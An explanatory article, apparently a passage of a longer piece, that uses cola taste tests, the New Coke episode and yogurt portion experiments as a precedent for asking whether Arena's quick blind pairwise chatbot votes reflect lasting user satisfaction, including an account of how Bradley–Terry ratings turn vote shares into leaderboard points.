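# Consumer Taste Tests and First-Impression Bias as a Precedent for AI Preference Rankings

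## How taste tests and chatbot votes are run

In a consumer taste test, ordinary buyers rather than trained tasters try a food or drink and say how much they like it or which of several versions they prefer. A short test takes minutes, and people answer after a sip or a bite. In a long test, they use the product at home for days or weeks before judging it. Companies have long relied on short tests, but some of their own researchers report that these can mislead, because the product people prefer after a sip may lose to another after weeks of use at home. This is called a preference reversal.

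The claim matters outside the food trade because the best-known public rankings of AI chatbots are also based on quick comparisons. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, visitors read two answers from anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. Part of what wins these votes may be first-impression appeal, meaning whatever helps a product in a quick comparison without making people any more satisfied later. If so, the ranking could differ from one based on lasting satisfaction, which is how people judge a product after they have used it normally and know the consequences. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the answer depends on conditions that food and chatbots may not share.

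### The three product tests

In a sip test, people taste a small amount of each of two products, often a mouthful from an unmarked cup, and say which they prefer. The tasting takes a minute or two. This is a paired comparison, meaning that people choose between two items without scoring either. The famous example is the Pepsi Challenge, a marketing campaign in which shoppers chose between two unlabelled colas.

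In a central location test, a company brings people to a hall, a mall or a laboratory, serves them one or more samples under its supervision, and collects their answers before they leave. The product-testing firm Highlight says these tests capture first impressions and immediate reactions. The samples are usually small, so many central location tests are in effect sip tests with a longer questionnaire. But the term refers only to where the test takes place, and a company can also serve a whole plate of food.

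In a home-use test, people prepare and consume a product at home as they normally would, over days or weeks, and then fill in a questionnaire. The questions can be the same as those asked in a hall. Wendin, Åström and Ståhlbröst (2015), in *Exploring differences between central located test and home use test*, note that companies use both settings to find out whether people like a product and whether they prefer it to others. These are separate questions, and the standards body ASTM has a guide on when to ask each. Researchers measure liking with a hedonic rating, a score on a numbered scale that commonly runs from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", and measure preference by asking people to choose between products. A person can dislike two soups and still prefer one, so a preference vote alone doesn't show whether either soup is any good.

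A textbook from Montgomery College, in Maryland, gives the main reasons companies don't test everything at home. Home tests are expensive, the company has little or no control over how people use the product, and a prototype is no longer confidential once it is in a stranger's kitchen. As few as 25% of people may return a traditional questionnaire. At that rate, a company has to supply 400 households to hear from 100, and those 100 may differ from the 300 who don't reply. A hall test needs only a few litres of the prototype and produces results the same day.

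The same textbook lists several advantages of home tests. People use the product as they normally would, and several members of a household can respond. Home tests suit products that tire the palate quickly, such as coffee and spicy food, because people can spread their tasting over time. They also collect reactions to the packaging, serving size, instructions and price.

That last advantage makes the two settings harder to compare. A hall test holds nearly everything constant except the product, so it is a better-controlled experiment on a narrower question. A home test changes the amount, place, company, packaging and duration all at once. If a product wins in the hall and loses at home, the passage of time is only one possible cause, and an experimenter who wants to show that time was the cause has to vary it separately.

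### An Arena vote, step by step

LMSYS, a research group with members at the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, opened the voting site Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), first ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The project became a company in 2025 and renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026. By the end of June 2026, it reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and it does not pay its voters.

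*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' research paper, describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt they like, since the site supplies none. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor votes for one answer or presses a button for "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Arena's *How It Works* gave the same sequence in October 2026.

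To keep the comparisons anonymous, Arena does not count votes cast after the models' names are revealed, according to its *FAQ*. The site also filters out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appears.

Up to January 2024, a typical chatbot voter chose between two short answers to a single question. Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 1.3 turns per conversation over that period, where a turn is one user message and the reply. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at most about three in ten went on to a second. The average answer was 269 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or around 200 words of English.

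The closest thing to a current figure for Arena is a share rather than an average. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) classed 17.76% of new prompts as multi-turn, counting only the first vote in each session. Related sites show a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, a study of votes on models that search the web, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues found that 77.6% of conversations had one turn and 13.7% had two. On Compar:IA, a French site of the same design, 88.7% of 137,113 battles had a single user turn when the user voted, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026).

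Visitors can continue a conversation after voting, but LMArena explained in its 2025 analysis that the site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session ran to 118 votes. Even that session was nothing like a home-use test, because the models changed after every vote. People can use one model at length in direct chat, where they choose it by name, but for most of the site's history direct chat did not count toward the rankings.

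In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began counting the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these battles include earlier conversation and tend to have longer, harder prompts and more coding. It also reports two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now corrects for both statistically. These voters have more context than voters did in 2024, but they still compare two new answers from models they have only just encountered.

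A larger departure came on 4 June 2026 with Agent Arena, a ranking of models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Arena derives the scores from people's working sessions instead of pairwise votes, using signals such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to try again. Arena still bases its text ranking on votes.

### From votes to rating points

LMSYS first used Elo ratings, which chess federations also use. An Elo rating changes after every game, so recent games count more than old ones. This makes sense for players who improve or decline, but most AI models stay fixed once released, and the site has a record of every vote. In December 2023, LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It estimates all the ratings together, regardless of the order of the games, by finding the ratings that make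 the recorded votes most probable.

In rating points the model is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Here A and B are the two models' ratings, and P(A beats B) is the predicted probability that a voter prefers A's answer to B's. The 400 sets the size of a point, so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400, which makes one unit on their scale equal to about 174 rating points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score, which doesn't change the predictions because they depend only on the gap between two ratings. It calls its choice of scale purely cosmetic.

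To go from a vote share to a gap, one solves the formula for A − B. If p is A's share of the votes,

A − B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If A wins 55% of the votes, p / (1 − p) is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.222. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.087, and 400 times that is about 35 points. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a model with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties also has a 55% share.

| Lead in rating points | Predicted share of votes |
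|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gaps that look large on a leaderboard can reflect modest majorities. In the December 2023 ranking, GPT-4-Turbo had 1,217 points and an earlier version, GPT-4-0613, had 1,153. That 64-point difference implies that voters would choose the newer model about 59% of the time. Even the lowest of the sixteen models, at 1,016, would be predicted to win nearly one vote in four against the leader.

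The formula gives each model a single number, regardless of the question or voter. Arena can add terms to it, as it does for style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If all 1,000 votes compared the model with one evenly matched opponent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points of vote share, or some 22 rating points. A million votes would reduce it to less than one rating point. But this margin covers only random variation in who votes on which comparisons. If people would judge the models differently after a month, more first-day votes would only measure first-day opinion more precisely.

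### What the procedures have in common

Sip tests and Arena votes are both blind paired comparisons. The drinker does not know the brand and the voter does not know the model, so loyalty and advertising cannot directly sway the choice. In both, an option can win merely because its rival is poor, though Arena voters can choose "both are bad" instead. Both also record immediate judgments. The drinker answers before finishing a can, and the Arena voter usually answers before sending the email, following the travel plan or relying on the medical explanation that the model wrote. Voters can run code before judging it, but the procedure does not require them to.

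In a taste test, the company chooses the drinks and every taster compares the same two. Arena voters write their own questions, so an Arena score averages over whatever people chose to ask. This may bring the vote closer to ordinary use than a sip in a mall, since people who ask about their own work often know what a good answer would look like. It may also take the vote further from ordinary use, if visitors type in riddles to see which model gets them wrong.

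Chiang and colleagues, who founded the project, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on their poster at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The poster shows a visitor asking a question, reviewing two answers and clicking on the better one. The losing answer is labeled "wrong interpretation" and the winning one "Correct, well organized". In this example, a careful reader can tell from the text which answer is more satisfying, but a preference reversal requires a case where the reader learns only later which answer was better.

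## The Pepsi Challenge and New Coke as market evidence

The best-known evidence that sip tests can mislead comes from the American cola market. Pepsi won blind tastings against Coca-Cola for a decade without passing it in total sales. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with one that won such tastings, and within three months public anger forced it to bring the old drink back. The published figures support the common interpretation of these events less well than its popularity suggests. That interpretation treats both as preference reversals, in which people prefer a sweeter drink when they take a sip but not when they drink a whole can.

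### The Challenge and its margins

PepsiCo began the Pepsi Challenge in 1975. A company representative at a table in a mall or other public place set out two white cups, one of Pepsi and one of Coca-Cola. Shoppers tasted both and said which they preferred, and the representative told them which brand they had picked. PepsiCo also built television advertisements around the test. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, in *Blink* (2005), describes a version in which committed Coke drinkers sip from glasses marked Q and M and invariably choose M, which turns out to be Pepsi.

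Pepsi won the Challenge by only 52 to 48, according to passages from Thomas Oliver's book *The Real Coke, the Real Story* reproduced in *Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024). That was enough to give PepsiCo the legal right to claim that its product was superior. Coca-Cola publicly disputed the campaign but privately ran its own blind tests, which by Gladwell's account favoured Pepsi by a wider margin, 57 to 43. On Arena's rating scale, these results are equivalent to leads of 14 and 49 points.

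Supermarket sales are some evidence against Gladwell's conclusion that Pepsi's advantage in blind tests never came to much in the real world. Time's July 1985 cover story reported that Pepsi had passed Coke in supermarkets in 1977, and that Coke kept its overall lead, 22% of the market to 19%, through soda fountains and vending machines. Restaurant customers usually drink whichever cola the restaurant stocks, while supermarket shoppers choose between the two, drink whole bottles at home and can switch the following week. Price and advertising also affect supermarket purchases, so they don't test taste alone. But if Pepsi became unpleasant over a whole bottle, its sales to these shoppers should have suffered, and it outsold Coke among them.

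### Where the sip explanation comes from

Coca-Cola was losing the Challenge when it raised the sip objection in its advertising. According to Kohavi's excerpts, the company replied that "One sip is not enough", because a brief taste might favour the sweeter drink but a whole glass would bring out the qualities of Coke. The version people now cite comes from Carol Dollard, who worked for many years in new-product development at Pepsi. She told Gladwell that she had often seen a central location test give one result and a home-use test "the exact opposite".

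Dollard explained that people in a hall may taste three or four drinks in a row, taking a sip or two of each, and that they tend to like the sweeter one. Over a whole bottle or can, he said, the same sweetness can become cloying. Gladwell adds that Pepsi has a burst of citrus flavour that fades over the course of a can, while Coke tastes more of raisin and vanilla.

Dollard's account is practitioner testimony, and it deserves some weight because she saw confidential results and had no obvious motive to belittle a format that her former employer kept winning. But Gladwell does not name the products she had in mind, give vote shares, or report how often hall tests and home tests gave the same result.

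The missing numbers matter because two tests of closely matched drinks will often have different winners by chance. Suppose 52% of people prefer drink A, both after a sip and at home, and a company tests 200 people in each setting. Each test has about a 29% chance of showing a majority for drink B. The two tests will produce different winners about 40% of the time, even though the setting changes nobody's preference. A careful company would ignore differences that small, and Dollard may have done so, but a reader of *Blink* cannot tell.

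A 2007 post on the blog Freaky Trigger, by a second practitioner who works in market research, makes a similar argument. It imagines an unscrupulous firm that pleases both cola makers by giving people a sip in the test for Pepsi and a small glass in the test for Coke, so that each client would win. The writer's colleagues used the example to teach careful test design. The post has no data either, and it has the preference reversing within one small glass, much sooner than after weeks of drinking at home. Yglesias (2013), in *Sweet Sorrow*, made the argument popular again by pointing out that Americans drink cans, 20-ounce bottles and Big Gulps rather than sips. He offers this as a better explanation of Coke's success than branding, but he cites no test that varied the amount people drank.

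During its search for a new formula, Coca-Cola did run a home trial, sending two cases of an experimental cola to each of 200 households of heavy soft-drink users. The company used ordinary Coke bottles and told the households it had "processed" the drink "differently". Oliver reports overwhelming approval. So the company had looked beyond the first sip, as Kohavi stresses. The trial is still a weak answer to Dollard, because the families had no second experimental drink to compare and the published passage gives no approval rate. The chemists also kept working on the recipe until September 1984, so the households probably drank an earlier version than the one Coca-Cola launched.

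### New Coke's test results and sales

Coca-Cola took the blind tests seriously because taste was the only explanation it could find for its decline. Between 1972 and the early 1980s, the share of soft-drink users who drank only Coke fell from 18% to 12%, while the share who drank only Pepsi rose from 4% to 11%. Roy Stout, the company's head of market research, noted that Coke had more vending machines, shelf space and advertising than Pepsi, and was competitively priced.

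Coca-Cola had found a sweeter formula while developing Diet Coke. According to Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing*, the company tested the new flavour on more than 190,000 people in 25 American and Canadian cities between 1981 and 1984. The final version beat Pepsi by 6 to 8 percentage points in blind tests, a split of between 53–47 and 54–46.

| Comparison | Brands | Split | Winner's lead in rating points |
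|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi over old Coke, Pepsi Challenge | Hidden | 52–48 | 14 |
| Pepsi over old Coke, Coca-Cola's tests | Hidden | 57–43 | 49 |
| New Coke over Pepsi | Hidden | 53–47 to 54–46 | 21 to 28 |
| New Coke over old Coke | Hidden | 55–45 | 35 |
| New Coke over old Coke | Named | 61–39 | 78 |

Rating gaps add up under the Bradley–Terry model, so we can check the blind results against one another. If New Coke was 21 to 28 points above Pepsi, and Pepsi was 14 to 49 points above old Coke, then New Coke should have been 35 to 77 points above old Coke and won between 55% and 61% of direct comparisons. The company reported 55%, at the bottom of that range, so the results are reasonably consistent. Sampling error was not the problem, because the margin of error would have been about 0.2 percentage points if all 190,000 people had compared the same two drinks.

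Coca-Cola announced the new formula on 23 April 1985 and stopped making the old one that week. Time's *All Afizz Over the New Coke*, published that June, reported that May sales were 8% higher than a year earlier, double the normal growth rate. Company surveys suggested that 120 million Americans had tried the drink and that 75% of them would buy it again. Pepsi reported a 14% rise for the same month, though Coca-Cola objected that the figure included other PepsiCo drinks, such as Diet Pepsi and Slice.

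By late May the company's consumer surveys had begun to turn unfavorable, and sales over the Fourth of July weekend were flat. On 11 July, 79 days after the launch, executives announced the return of the old formula as Coca-Cola Classic. By the end of the year Classic was well ahead of both Pepsi and New Coke, and New Coke's share had fallen to about 3%.

### Was it too sweet to drink in quantity?

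Sweetness is unlikely to explain New Coke's failure, because Pepsi had slightly more sweetener and was already outselling Coke in supermarkets. Time reported that a six-ounce serving of New Coke had 77 calories, five more than old Coke and two fewer than Pepsi. Nearly all the calories in a regular cola come from sugar or syrup, so a 12-ounce can of New Coke had only about two and a half grams more sweetener than a can of old Coke.

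The complaints also don't fit well with the idea that drinkers found New Coke cloying. According to Time, some of the most common were that it was dull and watery and tasted too much like Pepsi. The company's chemists responded to some complaints by quietly lowering the acidity, which makes sweetness easier to taste and would probably have made a cloying drink worse.

People who bought New Coke in May drank whole cans and bottles, and most told the company's researchers that they would buy more. The early sales figures aren't fully reliable, because publicity attracted curious buyers and some of the cans sold still contained the old recipe. But if a drink becomes cloying by the end of a can, buyers are best placed to notice on the first day. Opinion turned against New Coke only after several weeks of news coverage.

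Weariness that built up over many cans would fit that timing better, but tests after the launch count against it. Stout kept running them, and New Coke kept beating Pepsi when the brands were hidden but lost overwhelmingly when he named them. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* asked 100 randomly selected cola drinkers for their favourite. Most chose Pepsi, nearly all the rest chose Classic, and two chose New Coke. The same people then tasted all three blind, and New Coke narrowly beat Pepsi. With 100 tasters, a narrow win could easily be luck. The rise from two supporters is harder to attribute to luck, because first place among three drinks takes at least 34 votes out of 100.

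If these later tests also used small servings, they cannot rule out that New Coke would have lost over a full can. They do show that after two years on the market, drinkers still had not learned to reject its taste in blind tests. Naming the drink was enough to turn New Coke from the winner into the loser, without any change in the amount people drank.

In 1990 Coca-Cola renamed New Coke "Coke II" and relaunched it in Spokane, Washington, where its share rose to 4% and then fell to 2.3%. The fall looks like a novelty wearing off, but PepsiCo cut its prices and increased its advertising there during the test, which could also have caused it.

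### Losing the old drink, and hearing other people complain

The tasters had compared two drinks, but the launch withdrew one of them. Ira Herbert, a marketing vice president, admitted to Time that the company had not made clear enough to tasters that choosing the new flavour meant losing the old one. Klein (2015) writes in *Why Coca-Cola's 'New Coke' Flopped* that the researchers never asked people how they would feel about a replacement. That seems too strong, because they did ask whether people would buy and drink the new formula if it were Coca-Cola. Most said yes, but some 10–12% were angry and said they might give up Coke altogether. Damn Interesting's *The American Gustation Crisis of 1985* adds that some of these angry tasters had preferred the new flavour in the blind test.

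A paired comparison can't measure this anger, because each person gets one vote. Imagine 100 Coke drinkers, of whom 55 slightly prefer the new recipe and will buy as much as before, while 11 of the other 45 are so offended that they leave. The new recipe wins the vote 55 to 45, but the company loses 11% of its customers. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the taste. Gay Mullins, a Seattle retiree who founded the Old Cola Drinkers of America to fight the change, chose New Coke over old Coke in two blind tests, according to Time. Carlton Curtis, Coca-Cola's director of corporate communications, came to believe that withdrawing the old drink upset people more than the taste of the new one did. Commentators cited New Coke as a precedent in 2025, when OpenAI replaced older ChatGPT models with GPT-5.

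In focus groups, where consumers discussed the change, the angry minority also moved others towards its view. Coca-Cola gave more weight to surveys of individuals, in which the minority had no such influence. The marketing scholar Robert Schindler argued in 1992 that the real lesson of New Coke came from the focus groups, because they could show how opinion would change once people heard one another. After the launch, people across the country could hear one another's opinions. By the company's estimate, 81% of Americans knew of the change within a day. Its president, Donald Keough, later reported overhearing someone at his country club who liked New Coke but would be "damned" before letting Coca-Cola know it. Some bottlers in the South said that friends and relatives had ostracised them.

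Social pressure helps explain why the effect of the name reversed. Before the launch, naming the drinks raised New Coke's share against old Coke from 55% to 61%. After it, naming the brands made New Coke lose badly to Pepsi. The opponents differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but New Coke's reputation had changed much more than its recipe. This change also answers Yglesias's objection that branding cannot account for New Coke's failure because it had the same advertising behind it as old Coke. The name had come to mean something different to people who believed that the company had taken away the real product.

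Even so, the record does not distinguish the effect of the loss from that of social pressure, because people were complaining to one another about the loss. Coca-Cola's own history, *New Coke*, attributes the backlash to a bond with the drink that the company's taste tests had not shown. Customers had real reasons to feel such a bond, but this explanation is also flattering to everyone involved, including a company that had misjudged its market.

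### Cup letters, names and bottles

A taste test that hides the brand can still contain other cues, such as the letters on the cups. PepsiCo's testers usually put Pepsi in the cup marked M and Coke in the one marked Q. If people prefer the letter M, Pepsi gains votes for reasons unrelated to taste, and repeating the test with the same letters repeats the error. In "Pepsi versus Coke: Labels, not tastes, prevail" (1983), Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks found that labels such as S and L affected preferences. Testers can cancel the effect by swapping the letters for half the tasters. It is unknown how much of the Challenge result came from the letters, but even a small effect could account for a 52–48 split.

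Packaging can have a larger effect. Gladwell describes a series of tests that the consulting firm Cheskin ran for Christian Brothers, a brandy that was losing sales to its rival E&J. Each test used a new group of 200 brandy drinkers.

- With no names, the brandies came out about equal.
- With the names given, Christian Brothers gained.
- With the bottles standing in the background as well, E&J won.
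- With each brandy poured from the other's bottle, Christian Brothers won by the largest margin of all.

The client redesigned its bottle. The firm added one cue at a time, so its tests provide a controlled comparison, which the New Coke story lacks. The figures, however, come from the firm's own executives. One of them, Darrel Rhea, told Gladwell that Coca-Cola's mistake was to blame its lost market share entirely on the drink.

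Neuroscientists have looked for the brand effect in the brain. McClure and colleagues (2004) asked people who said they preferred Coke or Pepsi to choose between the two blind. According to the review *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, the stated preferences did not significantly predict the blind choices. The choices did correspond to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in judging value. Knowing that a drink was Coke increased people's preference for it, along with activity in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in another part of the prefrontal cortex. Knowing that a drink was Pepsi had no such effect. In a follow-up, Koenigs and Tranel found that the Coke label did not shift the preferences of patients with damage to the ventromedial region, which suggests that the brand effect depends on that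 region.

Kühn and Gallinat (2013), in *Does Taste Matter?*, served one cola mixture under several brand names, so the drinks did not differ in taste. The left ventral striatum, a region associated with reward, responded more strongly when a well-known brand name preceded the drink. The effect was larger in people who seldom drank cola. These experiments are good evidence that a brand name changes people's immediate response to a drink. They did not follow participants over time, so they do not show which cola people would be happier with after a month.

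In most smaller tests, people's preferences in blind tastings differed from their preferences among named brands. *Extending the "Pepsi Paradox" to Diet Cola* (Schallenberg and Palomares, 2015) found that most participants in South Carolina said they preferred Coke products, although Diet Pepsi beat Diet Coke in the blind test. Pepsi also beat Coke in a blind test run in New Zealand by the consumer organisation Consumer NZ, but when it asked the tasters which brand they would buy for their homes, the top three scored equally. By contrast, a student thesis by Parekh at Erasmus University Rotterdam found that ratings of Coca-Cola, Pepsi and a supermarket cola did not change significantly when the brands were revealed, and Parekh rejected the idea of a Pepsi paradox.

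### Can drinkers tell colas apart?

All of these preference tests assume that people can taste a difference. A triangle test checks. The taster receives three cups, two with the same drink and one with another, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. If a fraction d of tasters can really tell and the others guess, the expected share of correct answers is

d + (1 − d)/3

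So if half the tasters answer correctly, d is a quarter. Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin (2008), in *The Sense and Nonsense of Consumer Product Testing*, recommend also asking tasters how confident they are, because earlier research found that consumers are poor at telling products apart and overestimate their ability to do so.

Evidence on whether people can tell colas apart is mixed. Around 1950, Pronko and Herman found evidence that tasters could tell Coke from Pepsi, but no such evidence for Pepsi and Royal Crown, a third brand. Schallenberg and Palomares found that people who said they preferred Pepsi told colas apart better than those who said they preferred Coke. In 1998, Joel Dubow and Nancy Childs mixed Coca-Cola Classic with Coke II in varying proportions and found that few tasters noticed gradual changes. Dubow concluded that Coca-Cola could have moved to the new recipe in small, unannounced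 steps.

A narrow win means something different when many tasters cannot tell the drinks apart. Suppose that only a quarter of tasters can distinguish two colas, and that the rest split evenly. A 55–45 result then requires 70% of that quarter to prefer the winner. The minority who can tell the colas apart have a strong preference, although the overall vote makes it look weak and widespread. The other three-quarters cannot choose by taste, so a letter label, a brand name or a neighbour's opinion can influence their choices.

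### What the cola record can settle

The Pepsi Challenge and New Coke suggest that the winner of a blind tasting may lose once people know what they are drinking and what it has replaced. Arena's votes are also blind, so they are an incomplete guide to which chatbot people will choose, or miss if it is replaced.

There is much less evidence on Dollard's claim. To test it, an experimenter would give some people a sip and others a full can of the same two colas, with the brands hidden, and compare which cola each group preferred. In a longer test, people would drink the colas at home for several weeks, still without knowing the brands. Coca-Cola's test with 200 households comes closest, but the households drank from Coke bottles and judged only one new cola. There is better evidence from other foods, including yogurts that experimenters served both as a taste and as a full portion.

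## Laboratory experiments comparing a taste with a full portion

*Laboratory hedonic ratings as predictors of consumption* (Zandstra et al., 1999) compared people's reactions to a taste of yogurt and to a full portion. It is the closest laboratory test of Dollard's claim that a sip favours the sweeter drink. It supports the claim only in part, because people preferred extra sugar when they spat the yogurt out but not when they swallowed it.

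### One set of yogurts, four tests

Thirty-six people took part, 30 of them women, with an average age of 21. The yogurts contained 1%, 5.9%, 10%, 17.6% or 30% sugar by weight. In one test, people tasted each yogurt and spat it out. In another, they tasted and swallowed. In a third, they ate a fixed 300 grams. In the last, they ate as much as they liked, and the researchers measured how much they ate. Each time, they rated the yogurt's pleasantness and sweetness on a ten-point scale.

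The researchers then calculated, for each person, the correlation between the pleasantness ratings from each test and the amounts that person ate when free to choose. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and amounts rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Test | Best-liked sugar level | Average correlation with amount eaten | Estimated chance that people eat more of the better-rated of two yogurts |
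|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and spit | 10% | 0.45 | 65% |
| Taste and swallow | 5.9% | 0.62 | 71% |
| Eat 300 g | 5.9% | 0.75 | 77% |
| Eat freely | 5.9% | 0.81 | 80% |

The last column translates the correlations into the terms of a paired comparison. If ratings and amounts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that two yogurts come in the same order on both measures is

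1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. This gives 50%, a coin toss, when r is 0, and 100% when r is 1. The percentages are rough, since each person tested only five yogurts.

### Why swallowing matters for the cola story

The change from 10% to 5.9% looks like a small preference reversal within one sitting. People preferred the sweeter yogurt when they tasted it and spat it out, as Dollard would have predicted, but preferred the less sweet one when they ate a bowl.

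But shoppers in the Pepsi Challenge swallowed their samples, so the relevant comparison is between swallowing a taste and eating a portion. The best-liked level of sweetness was the same in both. Zandstra and colleagues concluded that a taste-and-swallow test predicts consumption better than a taste-and-spit test. That gives little support to the idea that people prefer sweeter products when they swallow a sip than when they have a full serving.

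The study could easily have missed such an effect, though, because the sugar levels were far apart. The "best-liked level" is only the best of the five tested. Suppose liking falls off evenly on either side of a person's ideal on a logarithmic sugar scale, the kind sensory researchers usually use. Then anyone whose ideal lies between about 2.4% and 7.7% will like the 5.9% yogurt best. Someone's ideal could fall by two-thirds, from 7.6% after a swallowed taste to 2.5% after a bowl, without changing which yogurt they liked best. Similarly, the apparent drop between spitting and swallowing could reflect a tiny shift in the ideal, from just above 7.7% to just below it.

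The wide spacing between sugar levels also limits what the study can show about colas. The 10% yogurt had 69% more sugar than the 5.9% one. By the calorie counts Time published in 1985, Pepsi had only about 10% more sweetener than old Coke. Any effect of portion size on a choice between two drinks that similar would be much too fine for this experiment to detect.

The correlations are better evidence for Dollard. They kept rising, from 0.62 for a swallowed taste to 0.75 for a 300-gram portion, even though the best-liked level was the same in both tests. So the portion revealed something about people's reactions that the swallowed taste had missed. The 0.81 for free eating is less informative, because the ratings and the amounts came from the same test. It is best read as a rough upper limit on how closely any rating could have correlated with the amounts eaten.

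All four correlations would probably be lower for commercial products. The yogurts tested ranged from barely sweetened to nearly a third sugar, and most people can tell from a mouthful that they won't want much of the sweetest one. Without the extremes, people would be rating yogurts they like about equally.

### Experience with the product

Lucas and Bellisle asked in 1987 whether taste-and-spit tests predict consumption. The correlation of 0.45 in the later study suggests that they do, but only modestly. Ratings of a swallowed drink can predict consumption about as well as ratings of the swallowed yogurt did. *Do children really eat what they like?* cites a study in which eight- to ten-year-olds' ratings of orange lemonade correlated at 0.49 to 0.60 with the amount they drank.

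Perez and colleagues found in 1994 that people's ratings of yogurts matched how much they ate more closely once they had experience of the yogurts. This suggests that a quick rating can draw on what a person learned from earlier portions. Regular cola drinkers have such experience of Coke and Pepsi, and can use it in a sip test if they recognise the taste. Nobody outside the company's tests had tried New Coke, so a sip of it was a weaker guide than a sip of either established drink.

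A few more mouthfuls may add little when the products are clearly different. In *Changes in temporal sensory profile, liking, satiety, and postconsumption attributes of yogurt* (2022), people rated yogurts with four sweeteners over three intakes. The average scores were 7.5 for sugar, 6.3 for xylitol, 5.1 for stevia and 3.7 for monk fruit. The differences between the yogurts did not change significantly from one intake to the next. Ratings of satisfaction and willingness to buy, collected after eating, put the four in the same order. With gaps this wide, liking could shift considerably without changing the winner, so the result is weak evidence about a contest split 52–48.

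### Tiring of a flavour

Researchers have proposed several reasons why liking might change between the first mouthful and the last. The best established is sensory-specific satiety, in which a person's liking for the food they are eating falls relative to foods they haven't eaten. It explains why someone who doesn't want any more roast chicken may still want dessert.

Rolls, Rolls and Rowe (1981), in *Sensory specific satiety in man*, asked 24 people to rate the taste of eight foods, gave them one of the eight for lunch, and asked for new ratings two minutes after they finished. Liking fell more for the food they had eaten than for the other seven. The researchers then served an unexpected second course, and how much people ate of each food was highly correlated with the change in their liking for it.

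In *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior* (1982), people ate chocolates of one colour and afterwards found the taste of that colour less pleasant relative to other colours. The chocolates differed only in appearance, so the effect does not depend on the body detecting particular nutrients.

These experiments show that people tire of what they are eating. This can explain a preference reversal between two colas only if people tire of the sweeter one faster. Suppose the sweeter cola starts 0.3 points ahead on a ten-point scale. If each sip lowers liking for both drinks equally, it is still 0.3 points ahead at the end of the can. If each sip lowers liking for the sweeter cola by 0.05 points more, the two are level after six sips and the other cola leads from then on.

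Some evidence suggests that people tire faster of stronger tastes, but it comes from studies of salt. *Sensory influences on food choice and energy intake* (Forde and de Graaf, 2023) describes experiments with tomato soups that people liked equally but that differed in saltiness. Saltiness made no difference to how much hungry participants ate when they had only soup, but when the soup came with a sandwich lunch, people who had the saltier one took in 8% less energy. An initial liking test would have shown no difference between the soups.

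### Fading sweetness

Flavours also change as people eat. In *From first to last bite*, van Bommel, Stieger and colleagues object that single-bite tests do not represent normal eating. They found that over many bites of yoghurt, the dominant sensations built up while emotions moved from high to low arousal. *Taste adaptation during the eating of sweetened yoghurt* (2000) tested yoghurts with 3.75% and 7.5% sugar and found that sweetness faded as people ate, while sourness did not.

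Fading cannot explain why a sweet product would lose over a full portion, because it has the opposite effect. If a yogurt tastes less sweet and relatively more sour by the tenth spoonful, a person should want more sugar in a bowl than in a taste, and a product that seemed slightly too sweet at first should improve. Zandstra and colleagues also found no difference in perceived sweetness between their four tests, so spitting did not raise the best-liked sugar level by making the yogurt taste less sweet. Fading could still hurt a drink whose appeal depends on an early burst of flavour, as Gladwell suggested of the citrus in Pepsi.

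### The effects of a large sweet portion

A bigger serving also delivers more sugar to the body. Three hundred grams of the 10% yogurt contain 30 grams of added sugar, compared with about 18 grams in the same amount of the 5.9% yogurt. Someone who spits the yogurt out gets almost none. Researchers use this difference in modified sham feeding, in which people take a drink into the mouth without swallowing it. *Intake, sweetness and liking during modified sham feeding of sucrose solutions* used this method with nine women to measure how sweetness stimulates intake when the effects that follow swallowing can't limit it.

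People can take account of these effects before they feel them. Rodents drink more of a sugar solution as its sweetness rises to a moderate level, and less beyond that. The usual explanation is that an animal becomes uncomfortably full after drinking a very sweet, energy-rich solution, learns to associate the taste with the fullness, and stops earlier the next time. Forde and de Graaf describe a similar process in people, who learn how filling a food is and use its taste to judge how much they want.

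In *Modulation of sweet preference by the actual and anticipated consequences of eating*, Martin and colleagues (2016) examined whether people's liking for sweetness depends on how much they expect to eat. In two experiments with 40 participants each, people tasted desserts and imagined eating either 15 grams, about a tablespoon, or 250 grams, a large bowl. The mouthful was the same size in both cases, so any difference in their answers had to come from the amount they imagined. The researchers concluded that both the actual and the anticipated consequences of eating affect the preference for sweetness.

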